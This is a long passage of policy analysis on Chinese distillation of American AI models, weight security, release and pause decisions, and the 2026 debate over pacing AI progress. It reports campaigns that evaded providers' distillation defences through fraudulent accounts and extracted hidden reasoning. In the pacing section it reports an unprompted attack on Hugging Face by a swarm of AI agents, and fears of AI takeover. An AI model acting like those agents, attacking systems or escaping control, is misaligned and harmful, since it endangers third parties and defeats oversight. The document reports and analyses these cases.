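In late January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but OpenAI did not publish the evidence. DeepSeek later told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which probably contained text written by other companies' models.

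OpenAI repeated its accusation in February 2026, as The Next Web reports, and Anthropic published the first detailed figures that month. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mostly through resellers that hid where the requests came from. In June it accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" against it. Uren (2026) reported the charge in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* and saw little hope that the United States could stop the practice. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers.

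The table gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges, each a request and Claude's response. Some of the counts come from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, and from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Before late February |
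| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Before late February |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Before late February |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

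The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they can't be added together. SCSP notes that the numbers are Anthropic's own and that no outsider has verified them. They are also a poor measure of training data, because some of the accounts Anthropic attributes to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and some requests were for engineering help. Still, the total grew so much between February and September that such errors are unlikely to explain all of the growth.

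The US government made its first formal accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American systems. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government promised in the memo to share intelligence with American developers and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Kratsios said the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. ASIS International's summary of the memo adds that they may appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

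Five months later, in September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI claimed much more in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six developers of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said distillation was the core of the developers' strategy and had significantly shortened their development times.

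The agencies inferred this mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies found the answers worth collecting, but not that they needed them. The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after R1, and two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions. But the American models released after R1 could not have been used to train the original version, which alarmed Washington in January 2025.

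### Kimi K3

Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. The September advisory repeated the claim that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture.

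The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed. Anthropic published its safety documentation for the model on 9 June, 37 days before K3's release. Pretraining, the first stage, which gives a model its basic abilities, probably took months for a model as large as K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5's answers only in post-training, the shorter stage that improves a model at particular tasks. Post-training strongly affects skills such as programming, where K3 did best, so the accusation could be true and still explain only part of the model's quality.

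Anthropic's own account gives the claim little support. In its September report, Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved models of the Fable or Mythos class. According to Infobae, Zhipu tried to distill Fable but moved to an older model after finding Fable's defences harder to get past. Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, a less advanced line of models. The government may have other evidence, but it has not published any.

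In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI separately accused people associated with Moonshot of being at the centre of an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group. Activity started low on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI did not say how many of the requests succeeded. Most came too late to help train Moonshot's K3, which was released eight days before the peak began, although Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that Moonshot may have used the material for that purpose.

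Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. This could affect how people judge Chinese models in general, since customers who got these answers would have overestimated Kimi. Testers can avoid the problem by downloading K3's weights and running the model themselves.

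The practice also exposed Chinese secrets to an American company. Among the forwarded requests, Anthropic found surveillance data from a user it believes was linked to the Chinese army, and login details belonging to major Chinese companies.

### Denials, threats and bills

At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side replied that distillation was a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, though Reuters found no document in which the government told companies to distil American models. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

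China's defence is partly right. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, notes that every AI developer distils, and that American companies distil Chinese open-weight models too. He therefore wants the government to punish the fraud (fake accounts and stolen credentials) but not distillation itself. American developers have also trained on other people's work without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

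The government has mostly threatened penalties. In April a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the administration to identify the companies responsible within 180 days, publish their names and decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to them. It would also allow the president to freeze their assets. The day after the Kratsios memo, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told its diplomats to warn other governments.

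*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had put no company on the Entity List for distillation. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025, but for allegedly helping the Chinese military. In early December VOA still attributed the pressure on Chinese developers to American companies' own safeguards and November's rule on renting chips abroad, and mentioned no sanctions for distillation.

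Sanctions would also hurt American companies. Many have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and Just Security warns that blocking the developers would raise hard questions about payments, hosting and licences. Threatening sanctions may be more useful than imposing them, since Chinese developers have a reason to stop distilling American models only if doing so would let them avoid sanctions.

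### How much distillation explains

The strongest claims about distillation's importance come from interested parties. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports chip controls, and it argues that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as evidence that the controls have failed, when much of that progress came from American models. This explanation is convenient for officials who designed or defended the controls. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations, who have an obvious reason to play down distillation, told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

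Published experiments show that distillation can work very quickly. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Chinese open-weight model on just 1,000 worked solutions from a Google reasoning model. It then beat OpenAI's o1-preview, released less than five months earlier, on competition mathematics. The student models in the Berkeley experiment had gained little because they lacked knowledge that ChatGPT had, whereas the later model already had the mathematical knowledge and needed training in how to use it.

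DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives a more direct comparison. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights in two ways. With large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learned from its own attempts, it scored 47 per cent on a hard school mathematics contest. When trained instead on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1, it scored 73 per cent and needed much less computing. A weak model therefore gains a great deal from training on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek added that going beyond the existing frontier would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

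Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. That fits the published experiments, but they all measure how much a particular model improves at particular tasks, not how many months a large developer saves by distilling.

If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is too little to replace pretraining. But there are almost 200 times as many exchanges as there were examples in DeepSeek's experiment, so they could supply most of what a developer needs for post-training.

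The timing of China's progress is a further reason to doubt that distillation is the main cause. A chart that SCSP reproduces from Epoch AI's index of model capabilities shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to roughly three in January 2025. The campaigns the agencies describe began in late 2024, near the end of that period. The gap grew to about nine points during 2025, while the campaigns continued, and was five in 2026, with Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158. But Chinese developers may have used American outputs before anyone was tracking this, and without distillation the gap might have grown further in 2025. SCSP cautions that such data cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

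Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and other laboratories soon got strong results with similar methods. He concludes that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. That seems the best reading of the evidence, though, as Just Security noted in April, the public record did not show how much any particular developer relied on distillation. The later accusations included much larger numbers but little information about how each company used the models' answers.

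### What blocking access would achieve

The effect of blocking access depends on whether distillation makes Chinese developers faster all the time or only saves them work at the end of each project. Suppose American models improve by one point a month and the best Chinese model follows at the same speed, seven points behind. If a share f of Chinese progress comes from American answers, and all access stops, the gap after a year will be

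7 + 12f

points. It will be 13 if f is a half, and a little over eight if f is a tenth, and it will go on growing in either case. But if distillation only saves two months at the end of each model's training, and Chinese developers can start work on the next model on time anyway, the gap will rise to nine and stay there.

Zhipu's troubles in late 2026 were the closest so far to a test. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November, but as of 26 November it was late. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, and that new limits on overseas computing could push the release into 2027 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model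 built on an existing one. The episode looks more like the second case, with a delay of months, but the evidence comes from one anonymous source, and large training runs are often late for other reasons.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects blocking distillation to have a quicker effect than cutting off computing power, because it interferes with the post-training of models that are nearly ready. He expects the loss of computing power to do more damage to the large pretraining runs behind each new flagship. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but might need a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to a person familiar with its operations.

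Anthropic argues that the two restrictions reinforce each other, because a company needs advanced chips to distil at scale. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from an American think tank, also recommends that the government address this link. A company does need advanced chips to train on a model's answers at scale, but Anthropic's chips generate those answers, so a follower that collects them is in effect borrowing its rival's computing power. Distillation therefore partly substitutes for chips, and becomes more attractive as they become scarcer.

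Without access to American models, Chinese developers could still reuse the answers they have already collected and distill one another's open-weight models. K3 is only five points behind Fable 5 on Epoch's index, so losing that access would set them back much less in 2026 than it would have in 2023.

American developers have responded by looking for suspicious patterns of use, checking customers' identities more carefully and better protecting their models' hidden reasoning. None of these measures works for long by itself. When Anthropic banned one large pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. American companies could do more by sharing information, but they share little because they are unsure what competition law allows.

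The September advisory also recommends giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers, much as the CIA passed faulty designs to Soviet spies. But a developer that mistakes an honest customer for a distiller would give that customer worse answers without telling them.

### Stealing the weights

Theft of a model's weights, which the owner could not take back, would cut replication time to almost nothing and give the thief even the skills nobody had thought to ask about. The thief would also have the full output probabilities, which ordinary customers never see, so it could distil the model into others as much as it liked without sending the owner any requests.

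In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. No government is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model, and the known cases involve documents and conversations. The New York Times reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023 but did not reach the systems that held its models. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies.

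RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal model weights and defines five levels of security against them. The fifth is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and the report concludes that reaching it would take much more investment over several years.

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger protections that limit how fast data can leave its systems and require two people to approve certain kinds of access to model weights. Limiting the speed helps because the files are so large. At one byte per weight, a model the size of K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Copying it out would take 32 days at one megabyte per second, but less than eight hours at 100 megabytes per second. Anthropic said the protections were meant to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated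 states or insiders.

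## Developers' decisions to withhold, release or pause, 2019–2026

A developer that keeps its weights secure must still decide whether to publish them, sell access to the model or keep it to itself. Withholding a dangerous model protects people only until someone else builds a similar one, and pausing does the developer little harm only if rivals cannot overtake it in the meantime. These decisions therefore depend on how soon others could catch up, and developers have sometimes published their estimates.

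### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue almost any text in fluent English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released only a version with less than a tenth as many weights. It acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers could already reproduce the full model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give others time to discuss the risks. It released larger versions in May and August while looking for signs of misuse.

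In June 2019, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own copy of OpenAI's full GPT-2 model, using computing time that Google gave to researchers, and would publish it in July. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to, because he had come to think that the field should practise holding back while the stakes were still low. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original.

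By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, but knew of no public release of a model that size. Two days after OpenAI reported this, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published one. They had just finished master's degrees at Brown University and had no earlier experience with language models. They estimated that the computing time cost about $50,000. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

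OpenAI was right that others could copy GPT-2, and it gained a delay of about six months. As with Leo Szilard's wartime campaign for secrecy, one capable group could end OpenAI's plan by publishing. Nobody is known to have done much harm with GPT-2 afterwards, so the episode gives little evidence about whether six months would be enough to prepare for a more dangerous model.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but never released the weights, so customers had to use the model through OpenAI's own service. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier of the think tank Rethink Priorities, examines how similar models spread.

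The South Korean company Naver announced a comparable model in May 2021, a year after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. DeepMind announced a larger one, Gopher, in December 2021, but had finished training it a year earlier. An outsider relying on announcements would therefore have thought DeepMind was about 18 months behind OpenAI, when it had a working model only about seven months after the paper.

Outsiders waited much longer for weights they could study. In May 2022, Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Its engineers had OpenAI's paper and nearly a thousand of Nvidia's best chips, but hardware failures alone forced them to restart the training by hand at least 35 times in two months. They also had to work out how to keep the training stable. Meta published the team's logbook, which recorded some of this tacit knowledge for later groups.

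Cottier named the cost of computing and the difficulty of acquiring expertise as the main obstacles to building a model like GPT-3. Two graduates could copy GPT-2 using donated computing time, whereas a training run for GPT-3 probably cost several million dollars. The higher cost reduced the number of groups that could build such a model, which makes it easier for the remaining groups to coordinate, but it did not delay the richest laboratories for long. Most of the remaining groups were improving on OpenAI's design, not copying it exactly, so a count of deliberate copies would have missed most of the spread of such models.

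### Anthropic's forecast to investors

In a 2023 document obtained by the news site TechCrunch, Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites this forecast as an example of the belief that AI could make a lead permanent by automating AI research. On this view, better models do better research, which produces still better models, so a developer that starts this process slightly ahead keeps extending its lead.

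That argument needs an extra step. Suppose two developers have equal resources, and each one's rate of progress depends only on how good its own models are. The follower then passes through the same stages as the leader, some months later. The capability gap becomes much larger as both speed up, but the lag in months stays the same. To lengthen the lag, the leader would need an advantage besides its head start, such as more compute or a way to use its stronger systems to hold the follower back.

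By 2026 Anthropic was making much less confident claims. In May it published *2028 AI leadership*, a policy paper in which it attributed the democracies' large lead in compute partly to American policy and warned against making it easier for China to catch up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026), Anthropic argued that the United States could secure a lasting advantage through 2028 if it closed the gaps in its controls. Its call for government help suggests that it thought others could catch up.

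The 2023 forecast has not clearly failed, because the later generations of models it refers to have only begun to appear. But Chinese models were still only months behind in the summer of 2026, and the company that made the forecast was raising money, so it had a strong incentive to tell investors that an early lead would last.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Although it is a general-purpose model, it had found thousands of serious security vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Two weeks earlier, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic had accidentally leaked a draft announcement that warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit vulnerabilities much faster than defenders could respond.

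Anthropic gave the model to the launch partners of Project Glasswing and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The partners were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explained that day that the purpose was to give software companies time to prepare.

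Anthropic first said only that it would "not be long" before others had such capabilities. When it widened the programme, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview powers Project Glasswing cybersecurity consortium* reports second-hand that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing for dangerous capabilities, gave a range of six to 24 months.

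Under these estimates, defenders would not have enough time to finish securing their systems. In a passage reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*, Anthropic wrote that securing the world's computer systems might take years, while AI capabilities would advance substantially within months. Defenders could therefore use the head start to protect the most widely used software first, but could not protect the many hospitals, factories and small companies that install updates late or never. Anthropic also wanted to use the time to change how software companies work, so they could keep finding and fixing flaws quickly once attackers had similar models.

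### Attempts to reproduce Mythos's findings

Within weeks, AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, challenged the idea that only Mythos could do this work. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company isolated the code relevant to flaws Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small, cheap open-weight models. All eight models detected the best-known flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD. One used only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. Another worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

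Fort concluded that the advantage lies far more in the system that security experts build around a model than in the model itself. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported this result and a second study that also reproduced much of Anthropic's published analysis.

AISLE gave the small models the few lines of code that mattered, already picked out from the millions in an operating system. The models could recognise the flaws in that code, but the test did not show that they could find them in a whole operating system or write a program to exploit them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE's researchers accepted that building working exploits might need a model like Mythos, and that people who cited their study often claimed much more than they had.

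The security company Semgrep tested models under conditions closer to Anthropic's. It gave open models and older frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tools for exploring code and asked them to find vulnerabilities. It also gave them a large hint by telling them which files contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. The essay cites this experiment against the idea that anyone could get Mythos's results by asking a cheap model a simple question.

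AISLE then removed that hint. Its *System Over Model* describes a simple program that scans an entire codebase with small models. The program repeatedly detected the same FreeBSD flaw and found new ones that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The new flaws are better evidence, because AISLE already knew about the old one when it built the program. But the program's usefulness also depends on how many reports people have to check for each real flaw.

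*AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* (Fort, 2026) also reports that, of eight FreeBSD security advisories published in April 2026, three came from an Anthropic researcher using Claude and three from AISLE. The count covers one operating system in one month and comes from a company that has a product to sell. It also measures discoveries, while governments worry most about exploitation.

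These tests suggest that some parts of the capability can be copied much sooner than others. Cheap models could already recognise a flaw in a short piece of code when Anthropic announced Mythos. This matters for defenders because every published repair shows attackers which lines of code to look at, and a weak model may then be enough to work out the flaw and look for machines that have not been updated. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos*, a LessWrong post about the AISLE study, describes it as more surprising that human researchers had missed these flaws than that AI found them. If nobody had looked carefully before, some of Mythos's success came from Anthropic's decision to search on a large scale, which others can copy once they have the computing power.

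### GPT-6 Astra and the rivals of Mythos

OpenAI decided differently five months later. On 1 September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this level, roughly, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, first to selected organisations and then to paying customers. It planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

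Anthropic had withheld a whole model, while OpenAI withheld one of its model's abilities. OpenAI's approach lets customers use the model for everything else, but the protection fails if somebody gets past the safeguards. It also gives rivals much more opportunity to query the model and learn from it than limiting access to selected partners does.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a forecast for Astra like Anthropic's for Mythos. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which allows a rough estimate. If that lag held, a model with Astra's hacking skills would become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027.

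Anthropic's forecast for Mythos has held up fairly well so far. OpenAI took less than five months to announce Astra, a model with hacking abilities serious enough to restrict, slightly sooner than the forecast's low end of six months. The two companies used different tests, so this does not show that the models are equally capable. Anthropic also predicted that "many other" companies would catch up, and OpenAI is only one American competitor.

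Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model that the British and American governments tested in the summer, did not match the best American models at hacking. Anthropic's range of six to 12 months, counted from Mythos's announcement in April, runs from October 2026 to April 2027, so it is too early to judge this part of the forecast. Anyone can download K3's weights and remove its safeguards, which makes it more worrying than a closed model of the same ability.

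### The lead condition in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets rules for how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models. In the early versions, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, even if its safeguards were inadequate.

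Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would take the lead. This is plausible when competitors are close behind and do not pause too. If Anthropic paused for six months with a rival one month behind, the rival would have the most capable model for five of those months, and customers and researchers might move to that rival.

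The condition makes a safety decision depend on Anthropic's estimate of its lead over competitors, which is hard to make accurately. A competitor's best model may be unreleased, as DeepMind's was throughout 2021, so a company that looks only at public models will tend to overestimate its lead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in underestimating its lead, because a small estimated lead allows it to continue. When it talks to investors, it has an incentive to overstate the lead.

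A developer in a close race will also rarely meet Anthropic's condition for pausing. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, developers cut safety most when they know they are close together, which is also when the condition would let Anthropic continue. The old promise was weak for a different reason, since a company that would lose its position by keeping a promise has a strong incentive to rewrite it, as Anthropic did.

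The pauses in 2026 had other causes. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI stopped some of its training and cancelled the release of a successor to Astra after its systems misbehaved, losing weeks to months. Strong competitors were close behind OpenAI at the time, so a developer may pause even without a comfortable lead if continuing looks dangerous enough or could cause it enough trouble.

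### The argument over pacing

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), which nobody had asked to attack it. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

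His three proposed steps did not include stopping training. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had already called in July for the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

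*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects could otherwise pull ahead. This limit is much like the one in Anthropic's policy, but it applies to a whole country. Amodei thought a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January he had called China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI.

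He therefore wanted to lengthen the lead while using up some of it. His measures included tighter chip controls, action against smuggling and remote access, and better protection of model weights. He thought they could widen the American lead over three to five years (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that he wanted the lead to be "as large as possible", which was also Jake Sullivan's aim for chips in 2022.

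Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but most measurements put China about seven months behind. The United States therefore could not slow down by a year and stay ahead unless it widened its lead first or China slowed down too. The measures he expected to widen the lead would take years, and he wanted the slowdown to begin much sooner.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported him. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. Their support implied that American companies could slow down somewhat without losing to China, but they did not commit to a shared estimate of how much. In January, Hassabis had put China's lag at "a matter of months". Alberto thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American position.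 According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the others, implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Trump rejected demands for a slowdown. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he said "whoever wins AI wins" and called the demands part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Mint's *'Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI'* also reports that he thought the United States must not lose the race. He assumed that China was close enough to win if the United States slowed down, and that it would not slow down in return.

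Not all of his policies followed from that assumption. NDTV notes that he had been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips and had not sanctioned Chinese companies for distilling American models. One reason was that China could respond by restricting rare earths, metals that American industry needs for missiles, drones and other products.

Chinese officials rejected Amodei's argument too. A foreign ministry spokesman called it fearmongering, and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". They had some reason for distrust, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while asking the United States to keep China as far behind as it could. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that an American lead might make China more willing to negotiate. But China would also have to trust the United States not to exploit that lead. To address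 this commitment problem, Amodei proposed seeking agreements that both sides could verify, or that were narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. He thought a broad limit on the speed of progress would be much harder to achieve.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but he objects that Amodei never says what China would be leading in. Better test scores alone do not produce drones, which also require factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers. A two-month lead in programming might disappear with the next release, but an ability to disable American weapons could matter even if it lasted only two weeks. Slowing down by "the amount of the lead" therefore requires choosing which capability to measure, as Kimi K3's uneven results showed.

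### How much the United States could slow down

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether Chinese developers would keep up their pace if American ones slowed. Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation, published research, cheaper training data and sometimes theft. The essay calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind a leader. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind with this help and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

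If that is right, Amodei's limit is too strict. Let L be the current lead in months and X the number of months that China saves by following. A China that had to find its own way would be L + X months behind, so the United States could delay itself by up to

L + X

months before China could overtake it unaided. With the essay's numbers, that is 13 to 14 months instead of six or seven. The American lead would still shrink long before it vanished, since Chinese developers could use American models to close most of the gap. They would then have little left to copy.

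The estimate of X is much less certain than that of L. ChinaTalk relies on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, which starts from the claim that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. This alone should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The Institute then estimates, from scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, or half of that lead.

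The result of the earlier formula for a follower with less compute, T = ln k ÷ ln g, depends heavily on the inputs. A 16-fold gap gives 13 months only if g is about 13 a year, which is plausible if efficiency improves threefold and the follower's own compute grows about fourfold. But Parrack puts a leading American laboratory's compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 times. With the same g, this gives a lead of about six months, close to the lead that researchers measure, which would leave little for distillation to explain. X would then be much smaller than the Institute's estimate, and Amodei's limit would be closer to right. The ratio between companies is arguably the better one to use, since each company trains its own models.

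The effect of a slowdown on America's lead over China also depends on how companies slow down. If they limit the compute they use for research, they lose some of their lead, though probably not all of it, according to ChinaTalk. If they keep developing at full speed but release models later, Chinese developers have to learn from older models. If distillation saves China six months and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months, the best public models would be weaker, but the true gap might hardly change and could even grow. But delaying releases does not slow the development of dangerous capabilities, so it would do little to address Amodei's fear that AI research is advancing faster than humans can control it.

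In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing research by having companies shift most of the compute they use to improve capabilities to serving customers and safety research. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on compute for improving capabilities from January 2027 would delay runaway progress by a year. That is longer than the measured American lead but shorter than ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months, so whether the United States could adopt the plan alone without losing its lead depends largely on X. Larsen and Dean think the year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use it to set up stronger rules.

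Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down for a different reason. He argues that its real advantage is in compute, where it leads by several years and about nine to one, rather than in models, where it leads by a few months. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. A laboratory with that advantage could match its Chinese counterpart's speed using less than a third of its own chips, and use the rest for safety, security or customers. If the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies in its economy and armed forces.

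This argument concerns how widely China could use a model more than how soon it could copy one. It is less convincing for dangers that need only one working copy, such as a new way to disable a weapons system. A nine-to-one average would also mean less if China pooled its computing power behind a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. Parrack takes that objection seriously, along with the possibility that export controls fail while America is going slowly. He also says a lead in models means little if China can steal the weights. He sees a slower pace as a chance to secure the laboratories that hold them.

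## Proposals to attack or sabotage a rival's AI project

Amodei wanted the leading developers to slow themselves down, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicted that foreign governments would use sabotage to stop any that raced too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, and keep it to itself.

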